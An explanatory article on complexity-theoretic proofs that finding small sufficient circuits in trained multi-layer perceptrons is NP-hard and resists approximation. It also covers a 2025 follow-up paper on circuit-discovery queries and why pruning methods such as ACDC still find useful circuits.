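# Federico Adolfi on the complexity-theoretic limits of reverse-engineering artificial neural networks

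## What belief about neural networks did the paper set out to test?

Federico Adolfi is a cognitive scientist who uses the mathematics of computation to study how hard scientific problems are. His 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol was on what he calls computational meta-theory. This means treating a scientist's task (given this evidence, find the explanation) as a computational problem and working out how much computation any procedure for solving it would need. Adolfi is now a research scientist at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, where he studies explanation in AI and the brain sciences.

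Adolfi wrote *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) with Martina G. Vilas, a computer scientist at Goethe University Frankfurt and Adolfi's institute, and Todd Wareham, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland. They presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in Rotterdam. The paper set out to test a belief they had met in psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and AI. According to this belief, because researchers can see and alter everything inside an artificial neural network, taking trained networks apart should be a shortcut to theories of the mind and to better and safer software. They called this folklore, and proved that one of the most basic steps in taking a network apart is computationally intractable.

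### Networks and circuits

An artificial neural network is a large formula built from simple units called neurons, after the brain cells that inspired them. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Because nobody picks the individual weights, the people who built a network that works well may still not understand how it works.

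The proofs concern the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network of neurons arranged in layers, each fully connected to the next. If h₀ is the input, the values in layer i are hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the biases. In every layer before the last, fᵢ replaces negative numbers with zero; in the last layer, it gives 1 for any number that is zero or greater and 0 otherwise. MLPs are also components of most larger designs, including the transformers behind today's language models.

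Reverse-engineering such a network means getting from its weights to an account that a person can follow. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, uses the term "inner" interpretability for methods that explain a network's internal structures, as opposed to its data or outputs. Adolfi and his co-authors adopted the term for the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour, which many others call mechanistic interpretability. A common early step is to look for a circuit, which is a subset of the neurons and the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient if, run on its own, it gives the same output as the whole network.

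A circuit can be sufficient locally, on one given input, without being sufficient globally, on every possible input. For example, a network might have five neurons: two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1; two hidden neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂); and an output neuron that gives 1 if a + b − 1 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1), a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. Deleting b leaves the output at 1, so the remaining four neurons are a sufficient circuit for that input. They are not sufficient globally, because on (1, 0) the whole network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

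They are not the smallest choice either. If we keep only x₁, b and the output neuron, b becomes max(0, x₁). The output then equals x₁, as it does in the whole network on all four inputs. So the smallest circuit includes b, which was inactive on (1, 1) and seemed unnecessary. With five neurons, anyone can find this circuit by trying all 32 subsets.

### Three beliefs, and the people who hold them

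The folklore Adolfi and colleagues describe has three parts. One is that artificial networks are easier to access than brains. Neuroscientists can record only part of a living brain and can seldom silence exactly the cells they want to. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every activation and weight, and can delete a neuron with a line of code. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, has built a research programme on this contrast. In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), she argues that proving causality is "much easier" in models than in brains because researchers can perturb and lesion models so readily. Among her examples is a study in which mice and an artificial network both learned a task composed of skills they already had. Removing the network's neurons that encoded the value of actions slowed learning,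 while removing other neurons as a control did not.

Frustration with her own field motivates Lindsay, who told a 2023 workshop that it "is not delivering", according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* By then, her team had found neurons in an image-recognition network that fired only for particular objects, traced the flow of information onwards, and learned that those neurons played no part in the network's overall ability to recognise things. She and the computer scientist David Bau later argued that artificial networks offer a "much-needed test" of neuroscience's methods of analysis, according to the abstract reproduced in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

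An earlier preprint, Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), gives the fuller reasoning. Lindsay observed that if a method of analysis yields a hypothesis about how a network works, the researcher can run the exact experiment that would check it, and can't blame an unrecorded brain region if the check fails. She concluded that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck", which is much closer to Adolfi's view than the word "folklore" suggests, and she even cited formal proofs that neural systems are hard to understand. Her claim is that each experiment on an artificial network is easy to run and interpret, whereas the 2024 proofs bear on how many experiments a given question requires.

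Another strand is the belief that trained networks already contain theories, which scientists need only extract. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, gives the most developed argument for it in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024, circulated from 2023). He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square. The physicist writes one formula to cover both, F = α/r + (1 − α)/r², and fits α to measurements. A value near 0 favours the inverse-square law and a value near 1 favours the other, so fitting α amounts to choosing a theory. Piantadosi argues that training a language model does the same over an enormous space of possible theories of language.

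Piantadosi then rewrites the formula in an algebraically identical form, F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ), in which it is harder to see which value of α gives which law. He concedes that with billions of weights in place of one α, it could be hard to tell what is going on, "even though the theory is certainly in there". The 2024 paper quotes the end of that sentence but omits the concession. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) objected that children learn a language from several orders of magnitude less data than the models consume. They also asked what it could mean for a black box to hide a theory. Adolfi and his co-authors turn that question into a requirement that, for the theory to count as available, someone must be able to extract it with the time and computing power that exist in the real world.

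Räuker and colleagues describe a practical version of the same hope, which they call "microscope" AI. They suggest that engineers might learn about a task by working out how a system performs it, perhaps better than any person can.

The remaining strand concerns size. Räuker and colleagues write that "Interpretability techniques should scale to large models", which they mean as a recommendation rather than a prediction. They argue that small networks on simple tasks have few uses, and that engineers can sometimes easily replace them with other kinds of model that are interpretable from the start. Their example is the capsule network, which was designed to be interpretable and did very well on handwritten digits, but had not become competitive on anything harder than a benchmark of small photographs. They also complained that many successes in circuit analysis had come from toy models and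 intensive expert labour, and that authors cherry-picked their best cases. Lindsay is more hopeful. She counts it as a benefit of artificial networks that they can handle natural stimuli and behaviour, which older hand-built models could not.

None of the people quoted claimed that an efficient general method for finding circuits exists. The folklore combines remarks that are mostly more careful in their original context, and its central inference is that networks should be easy to reverse-engineer because researchers can access their internals. Adolfi and his colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest treating these intuitions as conjectures. The inference is still worth testing because plans for research and AI safety can rely on it without anyone stating it. Testing it requires a measure of ease that does not depend on today's tools.

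### Measuring difficulty

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps a procedure needs grows with the size n of its input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. For a network of 300 neurons, n² is 90,000. The number of subsets of those neurons is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

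A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A road map can have exponentially many routes between two towns, yet a standard algorithm finds the shortest in roughly n² steps for a map with n junctions, without checking most of the routes. So to show that circuit finding is hard, one has to show that no similarly efficient method is available, rather than just count the possible subsets.

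The theory does this by sorting problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes longer. For example, "Does this network have a sufficient circuit of at most 20 neurons for this input?" is in NP, because one can check a candidate circuit by running it and comparing its output with the network's. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP.

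Proofs of NP-hardness work by reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. Suppose a known hard problem A translates quickly into problem B, and answers to B translate quickly back. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A. If P ≠ NP, A has no fast method, so B has none either. To prove that B is hard, the translation must go from A to B, a direction beginners often reverse.

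NP-hardness is a coarse measure of worst-case difficulty. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a particular feature of the input is small. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, illustrate this with two problems about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Vertex Cover asks for at most k points that together touch every line. Clique asks for k points that are all joined to one another. Both are NP-hard, but an algorithm solves Vertex Cover in about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the graph. For k = 10 and a graph of size one million, that is about a billion steps, which a modern computer can handle easily. For Clique with k = 10 and a million points, trying every set of ten would mean checking some 3 × 10⁵³ sets, and there is no known method that limits the rapid growth in steps to k, as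 the Vertex Cover algorithm does.

Vertex Cover is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), which means it can be solved fast whenever the named feature stays small, however large the rest of the input grows. Clique is W[1]-hard, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable for k unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal. The distinction matters for interpretability because a researcher may well be content with a method that works only for small circuits or shallow networks.

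### Earlier proofs

Ramaswamy (2019) had applied these tools to neural circuits before the 2024 paper, in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, a preprint from the National Centre for Biological Sciences in Bangalore. Ramaswamy considered an animal performing a fixed behaviour and an experimenter with ideal equipment. The experimenter knows the full wiring diagram, can stimulate or silence any set of neurons while recording them all, and gets a yes-or-no readout of whether the behaviour occurred. Ramaswamy posed six questions, three about sets of neurons that suffice for the behaviour, such as finding the smallest one, and three about sets whose silencing is certain to abolish it.

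For each question, Ramaswamy gave a reduction from a known hard problem. Each experiment can be translated into a modest number of computational steps, so if a small number of experiments could answer the question, they would yield a fast algorithm for the hard problem. He states the result as a need for exponentially many experiments, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP supports. That assumption rules out polynomial growth but allows rates between polynomial and exponential, such as 2 to the power √n. Even polynomial growth would be impractical in his setting. Most animals have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives, so at one experiment per second, a lifetime is too short for even one experiment per neuron.

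Two of Ramaswamy's points bear directly on the folklore. He noted that the reductions would still hold if the experimenter could manipulate an exact simulation of the circuit at will, and someone who owns an artificial network is in much the same position. Difficulty also depends on the question. He found that a quasi-minimal circuit, a sufficient one in which at least one known neuron cannot be removed, takes only about 40 experiments to find in a brain of a hundred billion neurons. But Ramaswamy framed his questions around nervous systems and behavioural readouts, and left open what happens in the specific architectures that engineers train.

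Barceló and colleagues did study MLPs, and they asked about single decisions. In their motivating example, a journal's software rejects a manuscript, and the author wants to know the smallest change that would get it accepted and which of its features were enough to get it rejected. Both questions are easy for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, because one can rank the input features by how much each contributes to the decision and take them from the top. This ranking doesn't work for networks with hidden layers. In an MLP the first question is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), and the second is among the hardest problems in a class that researchers believe is harder still. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a standard type of assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than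 for networks of 6.

These queries all concern which features of the manuscript drove the verdict, not which neurons did, so they don't address inner interpretability. Barceló and colleagues also named two limits of their work, its focus on worst cases and on explanations of single decisions. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham adopted their definition of an MLP almost unchanged, but asked about the network's internals instead.

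Adolfi had already studied part of this problem with Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen who has long applied complexity theory to models of the mind. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), they examined "circuit cracking", the task of working out which circuit in a neural network suffices to produce a given behaviour in response to a given stimulus, using a systematic way of experimenting. They proved that the task stays hard even if the researcher has a complete map of the network and unrestricted access to it, and even if an approximate answer is enough. They applied the result to a dispute within cognitive science over whether to approach the mind through its neural implementation or through its functions. The 2024 paper cites the result as a finding about experiments on biological brains.

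The remaining case was an artificial network whose weights and biases are all known, where the folk belief is held most confidently. Adolfi and colleagues asked two questions about it. Given an MLP, an input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output on that input? Given only the MLP and u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network on every possible input?

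## How do the proofs show that finding a small circuit is intractable?

Adolfi and colleagues call the local query, which concerns a single input, Minimum Locally Sufficient Circuit. They call the global query, which concerns every possible input, Minimum Globally Sufficient Circuit. The answer to each is "yes" if the network has a matching circuit of at most u neurons, and "no" otherwise.

A researcher would normally want the circuit itself, not a yes-or-no answer. But anyone who can find the smallest sufficient circuit can count its neurons and then answer the yes-or-no question for any u. Finding the circuit is therefore at least as hard as answering the question, so a proof that the question is hard also shows that finding the circuit is hard.

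### Turning a graph into a network

Theorems 1 and 2 establish that the local and global queries are NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from Clique. For example, a square with corners A, B, C and D and a diagonal from A to C is a graph with four points and five lines. For k = 3, a clique is a triangle, and this graph has two, ABC and ACD.

The reduction builds a network with one neuron for each point, one for each line, an input neuron and an output neuron. If |V| is the number of points and |E| the number of lines, that makes |V| + |E| + 2 = 11 neurons. They sit in four layers, with these weights and biases:

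| Layer | Neurons | Incoming weights | Bias | Value when the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| Points | 4 | 1 from the input | 0 | 1 each |
| Lines | 5 | 1 from each end of the line, 0 from other points | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 each |
| Output | 1 | 1 from every line | −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1) = −2 | 5 − 2 = 3, so the output is 1 |

A line neuron is active only if both of its end points are in the circuit. With one end missing, its sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The output neuron needs at least three active line neurons to get above zero. (In these proofs the output neuron gives 1 only for sums above zero, whereas the paper's general definition of an MLP has zero or above. Lowering the output bias by 1 reconciles the two.)

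The circuit for the triangle ABC keeps only the neurons for the points A, B and C and the lines AB, BC and AC, plus the input and output neurons. Its output neuron gets 3 − 2 = 1, so the circuit gives the same output as the whole network. It has k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 = 8 neurons.

The proof also has to show that a sufficient circuit of at most 8 neurons always reveals a triangle. Such a circuit must include the input and output neurons, which leaves at most six others. It needs at least three active line neurons and the neurons for all their end points. Any three lines have at least three end points between them, so the circuit has exactly three of each, and three lines among three points form a triangle. For larger k the reasoning is the same, because k(k − 1)/2 lines have at least k end points, and exactly k only if those points form a clique.

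If we remove the diagonal, no triangles remain. Any three sides of the square touch all four corners, so the smallest sufficient circuit grows to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 neurons, and the answer for u = 8 changes to "no".

A computer can write out the network in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for the local query would also solve Clique in polynomial time. The match fails if the graph has fewer than k(k − 1)/2 lines, because the whole network then outputs 0. Such a graph has no clique of size k, so the translation can handle it separately.

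The proof for the global case uses the same network. Inputs in the proofs consist of 0s and 1s, and this network has one input neuron, so there are only two inputs to check. On 0, every point and line neuron is 0 and the output is 0, both in the whole network and in any circuit taken from it. A circuit that matches the network on 1 therefore matches it on both inputs. The network only copies its input to its output, which is clear without reverse-engineering it, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing which neurons to keep.

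### Small circuits do not help

Theorems 3 and 4 use the same network to show that the queries stay hard even when the circuit is small. Suppose k stays at 10 while the graph grows from a hundred points to a million. The network grows too, but it still has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. The output bias stays at −44, and the circuit still has 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons.

A method that was fast whenever these features were small would find ten-point cliques quickly in graphs of any size. Clique would then be fixed-parameter tractable for k, which is impossible unless FPT = W[1]. The same is true of a method that needs all of the features to be small at once, because they are all small here.

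For any fixed u, one can still try every set of u neurons, which takes roughly nᵘ steps in a network of n neurons. This is polynomial in n, but for a million neurons and u = 57 it is about 10³⁴² steps. W[1]-hardness means that no method can keep u out of the exponent of n.

The paper's printed list of features for Theorems 3 and 4 mistakenly gives the maximum layer width instead of the number of layers. The full proofs list depth, and the construction fixes it at four while the point and line layers get wider as the graph grows. The printed version would also contradict itself, because a small circuit that runs from input to output has at least one neuron in every layer, so the network can't be deep. If the layers are also narrow, the network has few neurons in total, and trying every subset is fast enough to make the problem tractable. The theorems therefore cover shallow networks, but they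 leave open whether limiting the width alone would help.

### Approximate answers

A researcher might settle for a circuit slightly larger than the smallest. A polynomial-time approximation scheme would provide a fast method for each relative error the researcher might accept, such as at most 10% or 1% more neurons than the minimum. Theorems 5 and 6 show that neither query has such a scheme unless P = NP.

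The proof starts from Vertex Cover. In the square with a diagonal, A and C together touch every line, so they form a cover of size k = 2. The network this time has |V| + 2|E| + 2 = 16 neurons in five layers. Each point neuron reverses the input, giving 1 for 0 and 0 for 1 (weight −1, bias 1). Each of the five neurons in the first line layer gives 1 only if the point neurons at both ends of its line give 1 (weights 1, bias −1), and a corresponding neuron in the second line layer reverses the result. The output neuron gives 1 only if all five neurons in the second line layer do (weights 1, bias −4). On input 1, the point neurons and the first line layer are at 0, the second line layer is at 1, and the output is 5 − 4 = 1. The proof matches the cover {A, C} with a circuit that drops the point neurons for B and D and keeps everything else, which leaves 2|E| + k + 2 = 14 neurons.

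This match has a gap. The proof assumes that every neuron in the first line layer needs at least one of its point neurons, but the definition of a circuit doesn't require this. On input 1 the point neurons output 0, which is also what a deleted neuron contributes. If we delete all the point neurons and the whole first line layer, the second line layer still outputs 1 because of its biases. Seven neurons are then enough, whatever the size of the smallest cover. The match does hold if a neuron with no remaining inputs gives no output, an extra rule that the proof seems to assume.

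The theorems hold without that rule, because a simpler network is enough to prove them. It has one input neuron, a neuron for each point and an output neuron for each line. Connections of weight 1 run from the input to every point and from each point to its lines, and every bias is 0. On input 1, all five outputs are 1. Each stays at 1 as long as the circuit includes at least one end of its line, so the point neurons in a sufficient circuit form a cover. For the square with a diagonal, the smallest sufficient circuit has 8 of the 10 neurons (1 input, 2 points and 5 outputs). On input 0, every output is 0 with or without deletions, so the circuit also matches the network globally.

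If no point has more than B lines, this translation also preserves relative errors, up to a constant. A cover then needs at least |E|/B points, so the |E| + 1 neurons that every sufficient circuit must include are at most a fixed multiple of the size of the cover. A circuit very close to the minimum size therefore gives a cover close to the minimum. Complexity theorists showed in the 1990s that Vertex Cover has no approximation scheme on such graphs unless P = NP. This doesn't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Vertex Cover itself has a fast method with that guarantee, which repeatedly picks a line that the cover doesn't yet touch and adds both of its ends.

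Theorems 7 and 8 rule out a fast method with a fixed additive error, which would always find a circuit at most d neurons larger than the minimum, however large the network. Adolfi and colleagues sketch a proof that joins d + 1 copies of part of the Clique network into a larger one. If d is 2, there are three copies and at most two unnecessary neurons, so at least one copy has none. That copy gives the exact minimum for the original network, which answers the Clique question. Such a method therefore cannot exist unless P = NP.

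Theorem 9 concerns three kinds of less reliable method. The first always finishes in polynomial time and is right on all but a small number of inputs. The second always finishes in polynomial time and makes random choices, giving the right answer with high probability. The third is always right, but finishes in polynomial time only with high probability. A method that fails on 1% of networks fails on exponentially many of them, which is too many for the first kind. The proof has no new construction and relies on the NP-hardness of the two queries and on an argument from an earlier paper by Wareham about designing teams of simple agents.

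### The conjectures behind the theorems

Theorems 1, 2 and 5 to 8 rule out fast methods assuming that P ≠ NP. Theorems 3 and 4 rely on FPT ≠ W[1], which is a stronger assumption because it implies P ≠ NP but isn't known to follow from it. For Theorem 9, the paper mentions "strongly-believed or established" conjectures without naming them. The usual conjecture about randomised methods is that any yes-or-no problem they solve quickly can also be solved quickly without randomness.

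Until October 2026, a standard argument for FPT ≠ W[1] relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with up to three ways to satisfy it. If ETH were true, no algorithm could find cliques of size k in a graph with n vertices in f(k) times n to a power that grows more slowly than k steps, for any computable function f. This would be more than enough to show that Clique is not in FPT.

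ETH is false. On October 26, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, whose running time has an exponent proportional to n · log log n / √(log n), which falls below any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies had their results checked in the proof assistant Lean.

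The refutation removes an argument for FPT ≠ W[1] without showing that the conjecture is false. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that statements that followed from ETH may still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, worked out the consequences for parameterized complexity. The new algorithms refute a related conjecture, FPT ≠ M[1]. The class M[1] lies inside W[1], but W[1] may be larger, so it could still differ from FPT. Molter still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover many of the lower bounds previously derived from ETH.

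There are other grounds for the conjecture. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems*, a set of lecture slides, starts instead from the assumption that no algorithm can tell, in f(k) times a fixed power of the input size, whether a machine that may choose among several moves at each step can halt within k steps. Another possible starting point is the problem of finding a clique with one point from every row in a graph of k rows with k points each. Trying every choice takes kᵏ attempts. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider proposed the hypothesis that no algorithm substantially improves on this exponent, and showed that FPT ≠ W[1] would follow. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, note that a faster algorithm for k-clique, also from 2026, improves the exponent only by a constant factor. These are still conjectures, and one that experts had relied on since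 1999 has just failed, so the support for Theorems 3 and 4 is weaker than it was in 2024.

The theorems that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new algorithms imply subexponential algorithms for Vertex Cover, which remains NP-hard. They don't automatically imply them for finding circuits. A translation into 3-SAT would need variables for the neurons' numerical values as well as for which neurons to keep, and the saving is so slight that even growth from n to n log n variables would cancel it. In practice there is no saving yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

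The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990, gives a stronger barrier than P ≠ NP. It rules out exponents such as n⁰·⁹⁹ but allows the one OpenAI achieved. Brunner and colleagues showed that under this hypothesis Vertex Cover still takes nearly exponential time. The same is true of both circuit queries, because the standard translation of 3-SAT into Vertex Cover and the simpler network above each increase the size of the problem only linearly. A method that took 1.01ⁿ steps would still be consistent with all these theorems and hypotheses. That is about 21,000 steps for a network of 1,000 neurons and more than 10⁴³ for one of 10,000.

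## What did the later circuit discovery paper add and change?

Both queries in the 2024 paper are about small sufficient circuits, but researchers ask many other things about a network's parts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed a family of circuit queries and found that a few of them are easy. They posted a first version in October 2024, three months after the Rotterdam meeting, and later presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

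Much carried over from the earlier work. The networks are still MLPs, a circuit can still be sufficient locally or globally, and many of the proofs still translate Clique or Vertex Cover into a network. The later paper also considers the same five kinds of approximation and the same features that might make a query easier when they are small, with the misprint about layer width corrected.

### More questions about the same networks

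The new queries correspond to existing research methods. Researchers delete neurons (ablation), hold them at a fixed value (clamping), or copy their activations from a run on one input into a run on another (patching), and see how the output changes. The table gives the main results.

| Query | What it asks | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which u neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
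| Ablation | Which u neurons change the output when deleted? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | Which u neurons change the output when held at a given value? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Which u neurons bring another input's output with them when their activations are copied? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Which u neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
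| Robustness | Does the output survive the deletion of any u neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | Which neurons respond to every example of a concept and to no counterexample? | polynomial time | open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | Which sufficient circuit has at least one known neuron that it cannot lose? | polynomial time | open |

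The variable u is an upper limit in every row except the last three. The class coNP is NP with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, such as a set of neurons whose deletion changes the output. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Adolfi and colleagues wanted to count sufficient circuits because a rough search is more likely to find one if there are many.

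Gnostic neurons are easy to find because a program can run the network on each example and check the neurons one at a time. The hard queries are about combinations of neurons. Checking robustness is feasible if the chosen set is small, since a set of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to delete. For the global version, the number of input neurons must also be small.

As printed, the necessary-circuit query has a trivial answer. Every sufficient circuit includes the output neuron, so that neuron alone overlaps with all of them. Adolfi and colleagues do not allow output neurons to be ablated or clamped, and their hardness proof for necessity works if one also excludes input and output neurons from the necessary-circuit query.

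They used the same techniques to strengthen Barceló and colleagues' result about the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine an MLP's decision. Finding this set is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer.

### One input and every input

The 2024 paper proved that the local and global queries for sufficient circuits are both NP-hard, which left open whether one is harder than the other. The 2025 paper placed them in different classes. The local query is NP-complete, and the global one is complete for Σp2, which means that it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

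An NP problem is to decide whether there is a solution that passes a quick check. In a Σp2 problem, the solution must pass a quick check against every possible challenge. Here, the problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the network on every input. Most complexity theorists believe that Σp2 is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

The 2024 proof could not have shown the difference, because its network had one input neuron and "every input" meant two inputs. The new proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some k terms of an always-true logical formula are enough to keep it always true. This problem is Σp2-complete for formulas with three conditions in each term. A simpler example is the formula "x, or not x, or both x and y", which is true whatever x and y are and stays true without its last term. The proof translates a formula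 into a network by giving each term a pair of neurons and adding others that every sufficient circuit needs. For the example formula, this produces a network of 14 neurons whose smallest globally sufficient circuit has 12, because only the last term's pair can be removed. The network's behaviour is trivial, as in the 2024 proof, because it outputs 1 on every input.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to use existing software. Satisfiability (SAT), the general form of 3-SAT, is also NP-complete, but decades of work have produced SAT solvers that often handle large problems. Since the local query is in NP, a computer can efficiently translate it into SAT, with one variable per neuron for whether to keep it and other variables for the values that the kept neurons compute. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this as a practical option but did not try it on any networks.

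The same translation fails for the global query because it needs a separate copy of the computed values for every input, and a network that reads 784 black-or-white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. No other translation can be efficient either, unless NP and Σp2 are equal. A program could still alternate between two SAT solvers, using one to find a candidate circuit and the other to search for an input on which it fails, but the number of rounds might grow exponentially.

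### Interpretability illusions

Adolfi and colleagues use this separation to explain interpretability illusions, in which a simplified account of a network passes the available tests and then fails elsewhere. In one study they cite, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the internal vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. With those vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. A different simplification also departed from the original, but by slightly outperforming it on brackets nested more deeply than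 any in training.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a similar gap exactly, although for inputs rather than circuits. A classifier of handwritten digits reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to recover its decisions on all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Simas established this without trying every combination because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions that a program can compare.

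The complexity result explains only part of this, as Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge. A circuit that works on a few inputs can fail on others even when an exhaustive search would be easy, as in the five-neuron network described earlier. Friedman and colleagues also simplified representations rather than looking for the smallest circuit. The separation is more informative about the remedy, because a researcher who responds to an illusion by demanding a circuit that works on every input has taken on a problem that is probably even harder.

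### Quasi-minimal circuits

The main positive result is a fast algorithm by Adolfi and colleagues for finding quasi-minimal circuits in MLPs. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit stops working if we delete it. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one known breaking point. Ramaswamy had already used the idea of quasi-minimal circuits for brains.

The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and considers deleting them from the front. With none deleted, the network gives the right output, and with all of them deleted, it gives no output. So at some point in the order, deleting one more neuron must turn a working circuit into a failing one. To find one such neuron, the algorithm tests the circuit with the first half of the neurons deleted. If that circuit works, the second half must contain such a neuron, and if it fails, the first half must. Each further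 test halves the remaining range, so a network of 1,024 neurons takes 10 tests. The algorithm returns the last working circuit, which fails if the next neuron in the order is also deleted.

The search's result depends on the order in which neurons are deleted. The five-neuron network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons a and b, and an output neuron. On input (1, 1), suppose the order is b, x₂, a, x₁, output. Deleting only b leaves the network working, but deleting b and x₂ breaks it, so the search returns the other four neurons, with x₂ as the breaking point. If the order is a, x₂, b, x₁, output, the network still works after the first two deletions but not after the third. The search then returns x₁, b and the output neuron, which is the smallest circuit. It finds this circuit by luck, because deleting a alone would also have broken the network, and the search never tested that.

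Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the weights to help choose the order, or using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron. The definition itself is weak, because the whole network already satisfies it when the output neuron is named as the breaking point. Any practical value therefore depends on an order that puts dispensable neurons first. The search is also local. A global version would have to check each circuit on every possible input, so even 10 tests could be too many.

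### Why pruning works at all

Researchers find useful circuits in language models even though the ideal queries are so hard. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by pruning. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and similar "corrupted" prompts that do not. ACDC works backwards from the output through the connections between the model's components. At each connection, it replaces the value passing through with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

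One of their tests used GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But ACDC's success depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did poorly when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly when they were zeros.

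Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the queries they proved hard. They argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some of the useful properties of ideal ones. They think this explains both its good results and three common complaints: the circuits may not match the model on new inputs, may include unnecessary parts, and vary a lot with the task and settings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes another instability, in which the circuit changes when researchers change the examples that define a concept.

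This account plausibly explains the failures, but it does little to explain the successes. A circuit with 31,999 of the 32,000 connections could also be quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality cannot explain why ACDC found one with only 68. Something about GPT-2 Small, or about that task, must have made small circuits easy to find.

### From "no shortcuts" to ways forward

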